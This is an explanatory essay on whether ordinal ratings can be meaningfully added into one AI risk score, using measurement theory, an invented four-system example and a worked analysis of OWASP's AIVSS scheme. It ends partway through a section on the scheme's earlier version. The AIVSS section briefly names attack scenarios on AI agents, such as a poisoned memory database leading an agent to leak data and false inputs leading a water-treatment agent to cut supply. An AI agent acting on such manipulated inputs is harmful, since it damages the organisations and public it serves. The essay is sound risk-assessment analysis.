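# Adding Ordinal Ratings into One AI Risk Score: What Measurement Theory Allows

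## How an AI risk score is built from ordered ratings

An AI risk score is a single number that expresses how risky an AI system is. Companies, universities and governments calculate these scores when they consider building, buying or using a system. Many rely on an assessor's ratings rather than measuring the risk directly. The assessor picks a level like "low" or "high" for each of several factors, such as the harm the system could do and how freely it acts, and a formula turns the levels into one number. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers represent something and which calculations on them make sense, applies to the step from levels to a number.

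A *rating* is the level a system receives on one scale, such as 4 out of 5 for potential harm. A system's *profile* is the full list of its ratings, such as (5, 2, 2). A *composite score* is a single number made by combining the ratings in a profile, for example by adding, averaging or multiplying them.

### The five steps

Building an AI risk score takes five steps: choosing the factors, rating the system on each one, assigning a numeral to each rating level, combining the numerals, and dividing the result into bands that trigger decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) also lists five phases, but it includes the numerals in the rating phase and makes the decision a separate phase. Treating the assignment of numerals as a separate step makes it easier to see where they come from.

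Schemes differ a good deal in the factors they use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions. It has 65 risk questions in six areas, including the algorithm, the data and the impact on people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses twelve factors for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. These include autonomy, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can undo what the agent has done. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, announced a method for companies in *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025). It uses only four factors, including autonomy.

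For each factor, the designers write a few ordered levels, and the assessor picks the one that fits best. Liu and colleagues use three levels for autonomy. At the lowest, a human must approve every action; at the middle level, the agent acts but a human can intervene; and at the highest, it runs with no real-time oversight. Lehigh University's tool has six factors with ten written levels each, and every level comes with an example meant to help assessors recognise their case instead of guessing. Users can still interpret levels differently, which Liu and colleagues list as a main limitation of their scheme. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so not knowing can only lower the total.

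The third step replaces the words with numerals, which the first two steps did not need. It is easy to miss because most forms print the numeral beside the word. Liu and colleagues use 1, 2 and 3. Lehigh's sliders run from 1 to 10. OWASP, a software security organisation, scores ten traits of AI agents at 0, 0.5 or 1. Krisper lists several numberings for the same five levels from "very low" to "very high": 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, the even numbers from 2 to 10, and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. All of these keep the levels in the same order, and Krisper regards the choice as somewhat arbitrary and mostly a matter of convenience. *Recoding* means replacing a scale's numerals with others that keep the levels in the same order, as when 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 4.

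Each method then combines the ratings into one score. Lehigh's tool averages its six ratings. Liu and colleagues add up the ratings and divide by the number of factors that apply to the system. The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies its ratings. The Canadian questionnaire assigns weighted points to the answers, up to a maximum of 169. When every system has the same number of ratings, averaging ranks the systems in the same order as adding.

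Last, the designers divide the range of possible scores into *severity bands*, named ranges that each lead to a particular decision. In Canada, a score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The level determines, among other things, what kind of peer review a project needs and how far humans must be involved in the decisions. For example, a project that scores 90 of the 169 points is at 53%, or Level III. A second set of 41 questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, and a department that scores at least 80% of the points there reduces its risk score by 15%. With that reduction, the 90 becomes 76.5, or 45%, and the project drops to Level II, which has lighter requirements.

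Some schemes average the ratings but hardly use the result. Liu and colleagues worried that an average would hide a serious problem, so they put any agent with at least one rating of 3 in the High tier. Their sample decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is still in that tier because it may handle regulated data. They keep the average to separate Low from Medium, but one rating of 2 is already enough for Medium, so the average never affects the tier.

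### Why organisations want one number

A large organisation may receive more proposals than it can examine properly. A first pass with Lehigh University's tool takes a few minutes, so the organisation can screen every proposal and keep deep assessments for the cases that warrant them. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to score every AI vendor so that they can "compare unlike systems on a level field", and to score again when a contract comes up for renewal. Liu and colleagues also hope that organisations will build their scheme into procurement and deployment approvals.

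Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, compare the appeal of an overall AI score to that of grade point averages, consumer reviews and energy labels. They write that when a few people must look after many models, a summary score can help them decide where to start. They had in mind computed metrics, such as tests of a model's accuracy or fairness, rather than ordered levels chosen by an assessor.

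Other people may also need to check an assessment. Canadian departments must publish their final results, so outsiders can see which level a project received. Lehigh considers it an advantage that its recommendations map to the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST, because an auditor or a board may question an assessment.

People who build composite scores tend to know that a summary can hide serious problems. Lehigh warns users that a project with a moderate average and a 9 for privacy "is a privacy problem, not a moderate one". Statisticians who compare countries debated whether to combine indicators long before AI risk scores existed. The Joint Research Centre's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD published in 2008, cites a count of more than 160 composite indicators of country performance. It grants that one index is easier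 to interpret than many separate indicators, but says that it may disguise serious failings in some dimensions. It describes "aggregators" as wanting a single summary figure, partly because it gets the attention of the media and policy-makers. "Non-aggregators" would stop at the list of indicators because they find the weights in any formula arbitrary.

Both camps are arguing about whether a total is useful and how to weight its parts. With ratings, the first question is whether the numerals can meaningfully be added.

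### Stevens's four types of scale

The standard vocabulary for that problem comes from S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and ended without agreement. Its test case was a loudness scale that Stevens had helped devise. One member argued that a numerical law of sensation is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations would mean. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement comes in several forms. He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and sorted scales by how freely one can change the numerals while the scale still serves its purpose.

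| Scale type | Everyday example | What the numbers show | Permitted recodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Which thing is which | Any exchange that keeps different things apart |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Also which has more | Any that keeps the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | Also how differences compare | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero |
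| Ratio | Length in inches or feet | Also how many times as much | x′ = ax, with a above zero |

A football team can reassign its shirt numbers without losing anything, as long as every player has a different number. We can also change the numbers that rank minerals by hardness, but a mineral that scratches another must keep the higher number. The size of the gap between them doesn't matter, so squaring all the numbers would do no harm.

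Temperature scales have more structure than ordinal ratings, because equal differences stay equal when the unit changes. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86, and the two equal steps become 18 degrees each. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10, since the zero of each scale is a convention and 68 is not twice 50. Length has a true zero, so "twice as much" holds in any unit. For example, 72 inches is twice 36 inches, and the same lengths in feet are 6 and 3.

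Stevens used the recodings to test which calculations suit each type of scale. A statistic is suitable if it still holds after every recoding that the scale permits. The median is suitable for an ordinal scale because the middle case stays in the middle as long as the recoding preserves the order. An average needs at least an interval scale. Stevens therefore thought that "in the strictest propriety" nobody should average ordinal numbers, and that such averages are wrong to the extent that the real gaps between levels are unequal. But he allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction", since psychologists did it constantly and often got fruitful results. How binding his rules are is still disputed.

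### Adding words and adding numerals

The rating scales in AI risk schemes are ordinal to begin with. In the three autonomy levels of Liu and colleagues, everyone can agree that an agent that needs approval for each action is less autonomous than one that a human can interrupt, which is less autonomous than one with no real-time oversight. But the wording doesn't establish whether the second step is as big as the first, and it could be much bigger. Numbering the levels 1, 2 and 3 makes the steps look equal only because whole numbers are evenly spaced.

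Suppose an assessor rates a system "high" for harm and "moderate" for autonomy. The assessor could not say what "high" plus "moderate" equals, but coding them as 4 and 3 seems to give an answer, 7. Krisper likewise notes that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", yet the operation looks plausible once arbitrary numbers replace them. The numbers add no information about the system, and the total depends on which numbers are chosen. With Krisper's alternatives for the same five levels, "high" plus "moderate" comes to 5 if the count starts at 0, to 1 if the middle level is 0, and to 12 in the doubling series.

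Anyone can check that four feet plus three feet makes seven by laying two planks end to end beside a seven-foot plank, but there is no such check for adding a harm rating of 4 to an autonomy rating of 3. Stevens thought that plenty of measurement is possible without laying things end to end, but for an interval scale he required some procedure that establishes when two intervals are equal. A scale of written levels does not come with one. The two ratings also belong to different scales, so even if the steps within each were equal, someone would still have to decide how a step of harm compares with a step of autonomy.

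The sum may still be useful. Switching units changes numbers harmlessly, as the two thermometers show. The total is a problem only if a comparison between systems, or a decision about them, depends on which numerals the designers happened to choose.

### Four invented systems

In this invented example, an office rates four AI systems on three scales from 1 to 5, where higher is always worse. The first scale is the harm a system could do, from a nuisance to loss of life. The second is autonomy, from a tool that only makes suggestions to an agent that acts with nobody watching. The third is weakness of governance, from clear responsibility and working controls to no owner and no controls.

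| System | Description | Harm | Autonomy | Weakness of governance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closely supervised software that proposes valve settings in a chemical plant | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| B | An agent that settles routine insurance claims, with patchy checks on its work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| C | A tool that drafts benefit decisions for clerks, who review each one | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| D | An unsupervised agent that sorts playlists | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

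The lowest possible sum is 3 and the highest is 15. Suppose the office sends every system with a score of 10 or more to a review committee. The playlist agent and the claims agent go to the committee, but the chemical plant software does not.

The sums are correct and give the ranking D, B, A, C. What can the office conclude from that ranking about the risk of the four systems?

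## Why renumbering the levels can reverse a ranking

The office can conclude less from the ranking than it might seem, because the ranking depends partly on the numbers chosen for the levels. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, the claims agent ranked above the chemical plant software, 10 to 9. If the office had instead used the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, one of the numberings that Krisper lists, the same judgements by the assessor would have put the chemical plant software ahead, with 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 against 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 for the claims agent.

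The third numbering in this table treats the step from the lowest level to the next as much bigger than the other steps.

| System | Profile | Sum with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Sum with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Sum with 1, 10, 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plant software) | (5, 2, 2) | 9 | 20 | 33 |
| B (claims agent) | (3, 3, 4) | 10 | 16 | 34 |
| C (benefit drafts) | (3, 2, 2) | 7 | 8 | 31 |
| D (playlist agent) | (1, 5, 5) | 11 | 33 | 27 |
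| Ranking | | D, B, A, C | D, A, B, C | B, A, C, D |

The playlist agent falls from first place to last. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, and nothing the assessor recorded gives a reason to prefer one, so the ratings alone cannot determine which ranking is right. Adjusting the committee's threshold doesn't help, because with the doubling series any threshold that sends B and D to the committee also sends A.

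Some of the three numberings may be more sensible than others. Someone who knows that the top harm level includes deaths may have good reason to prefer the doubling series. Ranking A above B then depends on this extra knowledge, which the office would have to state and defend.

### When a statement about numbers is meaningful

Stevens asked which statistics suit which scale. Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford, applied the same test to whole statements. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) held that a statement using measured quantities has empirical meaning only if recoding them in ways their scales permit never changes whether it is true. In one of his examples, a psychologist has a test that only ranks people by ability, and divides each score by the person's age to predict who has the higher IQ. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old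 scores 7, so the older child has the higher ratio, 0.58 against 0.43. Recoding the 3 as a 6 keeps the two scores in order but raises the younger child's ratio to 0.86, which reverses the prediction.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this into the standard definition. They call a numerical statement *meaningful* exactly when no permitted recoding changes whether it is true. They illustrate the definition with two statements about the weather.

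The first statement is that the ratio of today's maximum temperature to yesterday's is 1.10. If the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the statement is true. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8 degrees, so the ratio is 1.15 and the statement is false. The statement is therefore meaningless unless a scale is specified, and even then it describes the weather only relative to an arbitrary choice. Suppes and Zinnes add that if the choice were not arbitrary, a meteorological experiment could show which scale is right, and that the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

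The second statement is that the change from yesterday to today is 0.95 times the change from today to tomorrow. With readings of 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the changes are 19 and 20 degrees, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the changes are 10.56 and 11.11 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95. This statement is meaningful because converting the temperatures multiplies both changes by the same factor, which cancels out.

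A meaningful statement can be false. In *Measurement of Pollution*, Fred Roberts (2009) uses the example of claiming to weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty. The claim is meaningful because it is false in every unit.

The definition also doesn't rule out any kind of arithmetic in itself. Some earlier writers had allowed full use of arithmetic only where a physical operation corresponds to addition, like laying planks end to end. Suppes and Zinnes consider only which changes to the numbers the scale allows, and they judge the statement as a whole. Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, for example, form an interval scale. We can meaningfully say that the average maximum was higher in January than in February, although averaging involves adding. But the claim that the maxima of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third is not meaningful, because moving the zero can change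 whether it is true. So any fault in a composite score lies in the claims people make using the sum.

The definition rests on the view that numbers in measurement represent relations people can observe. If an assessor can observe only that one system is more autonomous than another, every numbering that keeps the order represents the observation equally well. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed this approach in detail in *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971. The approach has had little influence on AI so far. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with modern measurement theory and proposes to build on this approach.

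"B has a higher score than A" is true with the numerals 1 to 5 and false with the doubling series, so if the office's scales are only ordinal, the statement is meaningless in the technical sense. Roberts grants that someone may regard equal spacing as an inherent property of a five-point scale, in which case the scale is not ordinal and the argument does not apply. Critics dispute whether a comparison must hold under every recoding, however extreme.

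### If each scale can change separately

Some comparisons stay the same after renumbering, and which ones do depends on whether all the scales must use the same numbering. Each numbering in the table applied to all three scales. But the office wrote its harm and autonomy levels independently, so it could equally number harm with the doubling series and leave autonomy at 1 to 5.

Changing each scale separately can reverse a ranking even when the scales are very good. Weight and height are both ratio scales, but Roberts points out that comparing the average of one person's weight and height with another's is meaningless. Suppose one person weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.6 metres tall, and another weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.9 metres tall. The first person has the higher total, 81.6 to 71.9. If height is measured in centimetres instead, the second person has the higher total, 260 to 240.

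When each scale may be recoded separately, one profile has the higher sum under every recoding if and only if it *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. For the first half of the proof, suppose that profile x dominates profile y. Every recoding then gives x at least as many points as y on each scale and more on at least one, so x always has the higher sum.

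If x and y differ and x does not dominate y, then y is higher on at least one scale. With three scales numbered 1 to 5, x can lead by at most 4 points on each of the other two, or 8 in all. On the scale where y is higher, adding 8 to the numeral of every level above x's level keeps the levels in order and gives y a lead of at least 9 points. This puts y ahead in total, so renumbering can reverse any lead x had. The same method works with more scales or levels, but the number to add is larger.

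A is above B on harm and below it on the other two scales, so neither dominates. Adding 8 to the harm levels above 3 renumbers that scale as 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, which raises A's score to 17 and leaves B's at 10. Both A and B dominate C, because A has more potential for harm and is otherwise rated the same, while B has the same potential for harm and is worse on the other two scales. D is the lowest of the four on harm and the highest on autonomy and weakness of governance, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any of the others. The office can say that A and B are each worse than C on these factors, but it can't rank the other four of the six possible pairs from these ratings.

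Comparing profiles in this way doesn't require numerals. Mathematicians call the result a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets*, a survey of such orders, lists the advantages of not having to weight the scales or turn ordinal scores into numbers.

 *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) adds that the conversion into numbers can itself introduce inconsistencies.

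### If all scales must change together

Sometimes it is reasonable to use one numbering for all the ratings, for instance when several people rate the same thing on one scale, or when the designers have made sure that a 4 means equally bad on every scale. This assumption rules out many of the recodings that could change a ranking based on the sum.

When all the scales share one numbering, the sum doesn't depend on which scale each rating came from. For example, (5, 2, 2) and (2, 5, 2) always have the same sum. So each profile's ratings can be sorted from highest to lowest before the profiles are compared. Two profiles' sums keep the same order under every shared recoding exactly when one sorted profile is at least as high as the other in every position.

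Half of the proof is the same as before. If x's sorted profile dominates y's, x gets at least as many points in every position and more in at least one. For the other half, suppose y is higher in some position, say the second, where its rating is t. Then y has at least two ratings at level t or above, and x has at most one. Adding the same large number to the numerals of level t and every level above it increases y's sum by that number at least twice and x's at most once. With three five-level scales numbered 1 to 5, x leads by at most 12 points before the change, so adding 13 is enough to put y ahead. For the first or third position the counts change, but y always has at least one more rating at or above t than x has.

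Sorted, A is (5, 2, 2) and B is (4, 3, 3). A is higher in the first position and B in the other two, so their order depends on the numbers chosen for the levels, even with a shared numbering. B leads 10 to 9 when the top level is numbered 5, but numbering it 6 produces a tie at 10, and numbering it 7 puts A ahead, 11 to 10. Sorting settles some pairs that dominance leaves open. For example, (5, 4, 1) beats (1, 3, 4) under any shared numbering, because (1, 3, 4) becomes (4, 3, 1) when sorted. But among the four systems, sorting settles only the same two pairs as before.

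In an example from Roberts, a shared numbering is clearly appropriate because there is only one scale. Experts rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3, and another gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. If levels 1 to 5 are renumbered 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100, the averages become 65 and 63.33, and the first group is now the louder one. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, discusses a similar example and notes that the original order would be more likely to hold if the two groups' ratings were about equally spread out. A's ratings, one very high and two low, are more spread out than B's, which are close together.

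The sorted comparison has a counterpart in happiness research, where researchers average the answers of thousands of people. They can compare two groups by the share of answers at or above each level. One group has the higher average under every numbering only if its share is at least as high at every level and higher at one, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give an example where this condition fails. In American survey data, the share of people who were "very happy" fell as income per head rose, but so did the share who were "not too happy". With the answers numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly as income rises. Average happiness rises instead if the step from the bottom answer to the middle one is more than 2.11 times the step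 from the middle to the top. Neither trend is statistically significant, so the data are weak evidence about income, but they show how the direction of a result can depend on the spacing between levels.

Such cases are common in wellbeing economics. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers in the field. About 60% of the estimates change sign under at least one order-preserving recoding of the ratings. The share falls to about 25% when counting only recodings that the researchers consider plausible based on experiments on how people use such scales.

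Some ways of combining ratings avoid the problem because they only compare levels. One is to take the highest rating. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores chatbot answers this way because it treats severity as ordinal.

### How often the ratings leave a pair open

A simple calculation shows how many pairs of profiles dominance cannot settle. Take three five-level scales and draw two profiles at random, with every level equally likely and every rating independent of the others. On one scale there are 25 equally likely pairs of levels, and in 15 of them the first profile is at least as high as the second, a probability of 0.6. The probability that this holds on all three scales is 0.6³ = 0.216. It is also 0.216 the other way round. Both cases include identical profiles, which have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so one must subtract that once:

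0.216 + 0.216 − 0.008 = 0.424

In the remaining 57.6% of pairs, each profile is higher than the other somewhere, and neither dominates.

With k scales of m levels each, the probability on a single scale is p = (m + 1)/2m, and the share of open pairs is 1 − 2pᵏ + (1/m)ᵏ. This share grows quickly with the number of scales, because one scale that ranks the pair the other way is enough to prevent dominance.

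| Scales | Levels on each | Scheme with this shape | Pairs in which neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | | 32.0% |
| 3 | 5 | The invented office | 57.6% |
| 6 | 10 | Lehigh University | 94.5% |
| 10 | 3 | OWASP's ten traits | 96.5% |
| 12 | 3 | Liu and colleagues | 98.5% |

For ten three-level scales, p is 6/9, so the chance that one profile rates at least as high as the other on every scale is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.0173. Doubling that, because either profile could be the higher one, gives 0.0347. The correction for identical profiles is negligible, so the ranking of about 96.5% of pairs depends on how the levels are numbered.

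Real ratings would probably give lower figures. If systems that act more freely also tend to have weaker governance and do more harm, dominance is more common. If autonomy and governance always receive the same rating, the office's three scales behave like two, and the share drops from 57.6% to 32%. The share also drops if assessors use some levels much more than others, because ties become more frequent. It rises if high ratings on one scale tend to go with low ratings on another, for example if organisations put their strictest controls on their most harmful systems.

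Requiring every scale to use the same numbering also reduces the number of open pairs, those whose order the ratings do not determine. Among all 15,625 ordered pairs of profiles on three five-level scales, the sorted comparison leaves 3,330 (21.3%) open. The sum may still happen to rank an open pair correctly.

### Averages, differences and percentages

Besides using scores to rank, organisations average them across departments, report how far a score has fallen, and express the fall as a percentage. In Stevens's terms, each of these uses needs more than an ordinal scale, so a correct ranking is not enough to justify them.

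Suppose the office learned that its original ranking, D, B, A, C, is right. The scores 11, 10, 9 and 7 would then be a sound scale of risk, but only an ordinal one. Suppose also that one department runs D and C, averaging 9, and another runs A and B, averaging 9.5. The second looks riskier. If D's score were 13 instead of 11, the ranking would be the same, but the first department would average 10 and look riskier. To compare the averages, the office must know how much riskier D is than the others.

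Renumbering can also change which of two score differences is larger. Suppose better controls lower B's governance rating from 4 to 2, and a design change lowers A's harm rating from 5 to 4. Both changes are improvements under any numbering, because each lowers one rating and leaves the others the same. With the numerals 1 to 5, B improves by 2 points and A by 1. With the doubling series, B improves by 6 and A by 8. An office that can pay for only one change and picks the larger improvement would choose B's with the first numbering and A's with the second.

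A percentage change in a score is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero as well as equal steps. B's improvement takes its score from 10 to 8, a reduction of 20%. If the office numbers its levels from 0 to 4, the step sizes and the rankings of sums stay the same, but B goes from 7 to 5, a reduction of 29%. The lowest sum on the original scales is 3, and the office has no reason to think 0 points would mean no risk.

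People who use such scores sometimes acknowledge this. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, multiplies three ordinal ratings. It lists among the method's weaknesses that, unless the numbers correspond to well-defined intervals, phrases such as "twice the risk" lack formal validity and averaging across raters is unjustified.

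The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat takes 15% off the risk score of a project with strong mitigation. For a project with 102 of the 169 points, the deduction lowers the score to 86.7, or 51%, which is still Level III. If 20 points were added to every project's score and to every boundary between levels, each project would, before the deduction, be in the same level as it was and the same distance from every other project. But the 15% would now be taken from 122 points instead of 102, so the project would end up at 103.7, below the new boundary of 104.5 and therefore in Level II. The deduction can still reward departments that manage their risks well, but reading it as a 15% cut in risk requires evidence that zero points means no risk and that every point stands for the same amount of risk.

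## OWASP's severity score for AI agents, worked through

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates the severity of security weaknesses in AI agents, can be used to test how much the choice of numerals matters in a published scheme, which the invented office with four systems cannot show. Its manual gives every rating and every step of the arithmetic for ten worked examples, so anyone can change one numeral and recalculate. Huang (2026), who helps lead the project, announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It was still current in July, according to *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* (Westcott, 2026), and no later version appears to have followed.

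### How the score is calculated

To score a technical flaw with AIVSS, the assessor first looks up or works out its CVSS v4.0 base score. CVSS is the security industry's usual 0-to-10 measure of severity, and its scores rest on experts' judgements of groups of similar flaws. The assessor then adds points for the agent that contains the flaw. OWASP reasons that a flaw exposing a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor.

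To decide how many points to add, the assessor rates ten factors: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and self-modification. Each factor gets 0 for "none", 0.5 for "partial" or 1 for "full". A rubric describes all thirty levels. For instance, an agent has partial autonomy if it acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks, and full autonomy if it does so in production or critical systems. It has partial self-modification if it can rewrite only its own prompts or configuration, and full self-modification if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code.

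The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. The sum determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent fills:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rounds the result to the nearest tenth and reads off a severity band.

| Part of the scheme | Values |
|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw; 0.97 if a working exploit exists; 0.50 if there is no known exploit |
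| Mitigation factor | 1.00 for no or weak mitigation; 0.83 for partial; 0.67 for strong |
| Severity bands | Critical from 9.0 up; High from 7.0 to 8.9; Medium from 4.0 to 6.9; Low from 0.1 to 3.9 |

The defaults are 0.97 and 1.00, and all ten examples use them.

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so partial mitigation caps the result at 8.3 and strong mitigation, with a factor of 0.67, caps it at 6.7. A weakness can therefore be rated Critical only if its mitigation is weak or absent, and one with strong mitigation cannot even be rated High, however bad the flaw is. OWASP describes 0.67 as a provisional value that the designers agreed on and expect to calibrate with data from real deployments.

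### Changing only the value of "partial"

In the example on memory manipulation, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a company's public relations agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal information. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8. Six factors get a full rating, three get a partial one (tools, unpredictability and contact with other agents), and changing identities gets 0. The factor sum is 6 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the score is

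5.8 + (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 5.8 + 3.06 = 8.86

This rounds to 8.9, which is High. Now suppose that the designers had numbered the three levels 0, 0.6 and 1. The assessor's judgements stay the same, but the factor sum becomes 6 + 3 × 0.6 = 7.8:

5.8 + 4.2 × 0.78 × 0.97 = 5.8 + 3.18 = 8.98

This rounds to 9.0, which is Critical.

This recoding is milder than those in the previous section because it leaves "none" at 0 and "full" at 1 and gives "partial" the same value on all ten factors. If each factor could have its own value for "partial", changing one of them would be enough. With "partial" at 0.75 for tools and 0.5 for the other nine factors, the factor sum is 7.75 and memory manipulation again scores 9.0.

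Recoding can also reorder the examples. In the one on identity impersonation, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive. In the one on critical systems, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. OWASP scores them 9.3 and 9.2. If p stands for the value of "partial", the scores before rounding are:

Identity impersonation: 7.4 + 2.6 × 0.97 × (7 + p) ÷ 10 = 9.165 + 0.252p

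Critical systems: 6.9 + 3.1 × 0.97 × (6 + 3p) ÷ 10 = 8.704 + 0.902p

The water treatment score rises faster with p because it has three partial ratings, while the deepfake score has one, and because it has a larger gap to fill. The two scores are equal when 0.461 = 0.650p, or p ≈ 0.71. Above that, the water treatment case ranks higher. At p = 0.9, for example, it scores 9.5 and the deepfake case scores 9.4.

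The same calculation for all ten examples shows how far "partial" can move from 0.5 before a band changes.

| Example | CVSS | Full ratings | Partial ratings | AIVSS v0.8 | Values of "partial" that keep the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9 | 1 | 10.0, Critical | Any |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8 | 2 | 9.9, Critical | Any |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7 | 2 | 9.7, Critical | Any |
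| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6 | 1 | 9.7, Critical | Any |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 6 | 4 | 9.4, Critical | 0.15 or more |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7 | 1 | 9.3, Critical | Any |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 6 | 3 | 9.2, Critical | 0.28 or more |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6 | 3 | 8.9, High | 0.57 or less |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 5 | 3 | 8.3, High | Any |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6 | 1 | 7.1, High | 0.33 or more |

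Six of the ten bands stay the same whatever value between 0 and 1 "partial" is given, mostly because the CVSS score or the full ratings put the example well inside its band. All ten hold if "partial" is worth between 0.33 and 0.57, so someone who is confident that it is close to 0.5 can trust these bands. But the rubric gives no reason for that confidence. An agent confined to a sandbox may pose much less than half the risk of one acting in production. An agent that can rewrite its own prompts may pose much more than half the risk of one that can also change its tools.

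### What the caveat about ordinal scores covers

OWASP acknowledges the limits of the scores in a section of its manual on ordinal and interval scales. It explains that the step from 5 to 6 does not represent the same difference in real-world impact as the step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores across findings, because the result would have "no meaningful interpretation". It also tells them to go by the severity band and ignore the decimals, so that 9.4 and 9.7 get the same priority. A difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 versus 7.2, still counts.

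OWASP's ban on averaging scores across findings is sound, for the reason Stevens gave, but the formula for each score itself averages ordinal ratings. Dividing the factor sum by 10 gives the mean of the ten ratings, and OWASP calls their scale ordinal too, in an appendix on the reporting format. The formula also treats CVSS points as equal steps when it subtracts the CVSS score from 10 and adds a percentage of the difference to that score.

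An ordinal score must still put cases in the right order, and the order of the deepfake and water treatment cases depends on the value assigned to "partial". Calling the final score ordinal therefore does not solve the problem.

A team that follows the advice to read bands will treat that pair alike, because both are Critical for any value of "partial" from 0.28 up. But seven of the ten examples are Critical, and under the same advice the team can't rank those seven by score.

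Memory manipulation is a harder case, because the recoding moves its score across a boundary. The advice makes the gap between 8.9 and 9.0 matter more than the gap between 9.0 and 10.0, and changing one numeral is enough to close it. Any system of thresholds has borderline cases. A better thermometer can show whether a patient who reads 37.9 degrees is really below a 38-degree threshold for fever, but examining the public relations agent more closely would not show whether "partial" is worth 0.5 or 0.6. That would take evidence about how much risk partial autonomy or partial tool access adds. For the previous version, OWASP explained the three-point scale as a pragmatic choice to make ratings repeatable, which is a good reason for having few levels but doesn't establish how far apart they are.

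Designers could offset this change by also moving the boundary. Memory manipulation ranks eighth of the ten examples whether "partial" is 0.5 or 0.6, so setting the Critical threshold at 9.1 for the second numbering would keep every example in its original band. The boundaries are meaningful only for the numbers chosen for the ratings. But OWASP took its boundaries from CVSS for consistency between the two systems, while warning that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS base scores.

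The effect of crossing a band boundary depends on how an organisation uses the bands. OWASP recommends that a committee classify each agent as high, moderate or low risk before release. This classification determines how much testing the agent needs and whether the decision goes to senior managers. The committee is supposed to use judgement alongside the scores, so it can take into account that an 8.9 is nearly Critical, which an automated rule that blocks every Critical finding could not do.

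### The same weakness under two versions

The previous version of the scheme, v0.5, used a different formula. It took the mean of the CVSS score and the factor sum, and multiplied it by the threat multiplier:

AIVSS v0.5 = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

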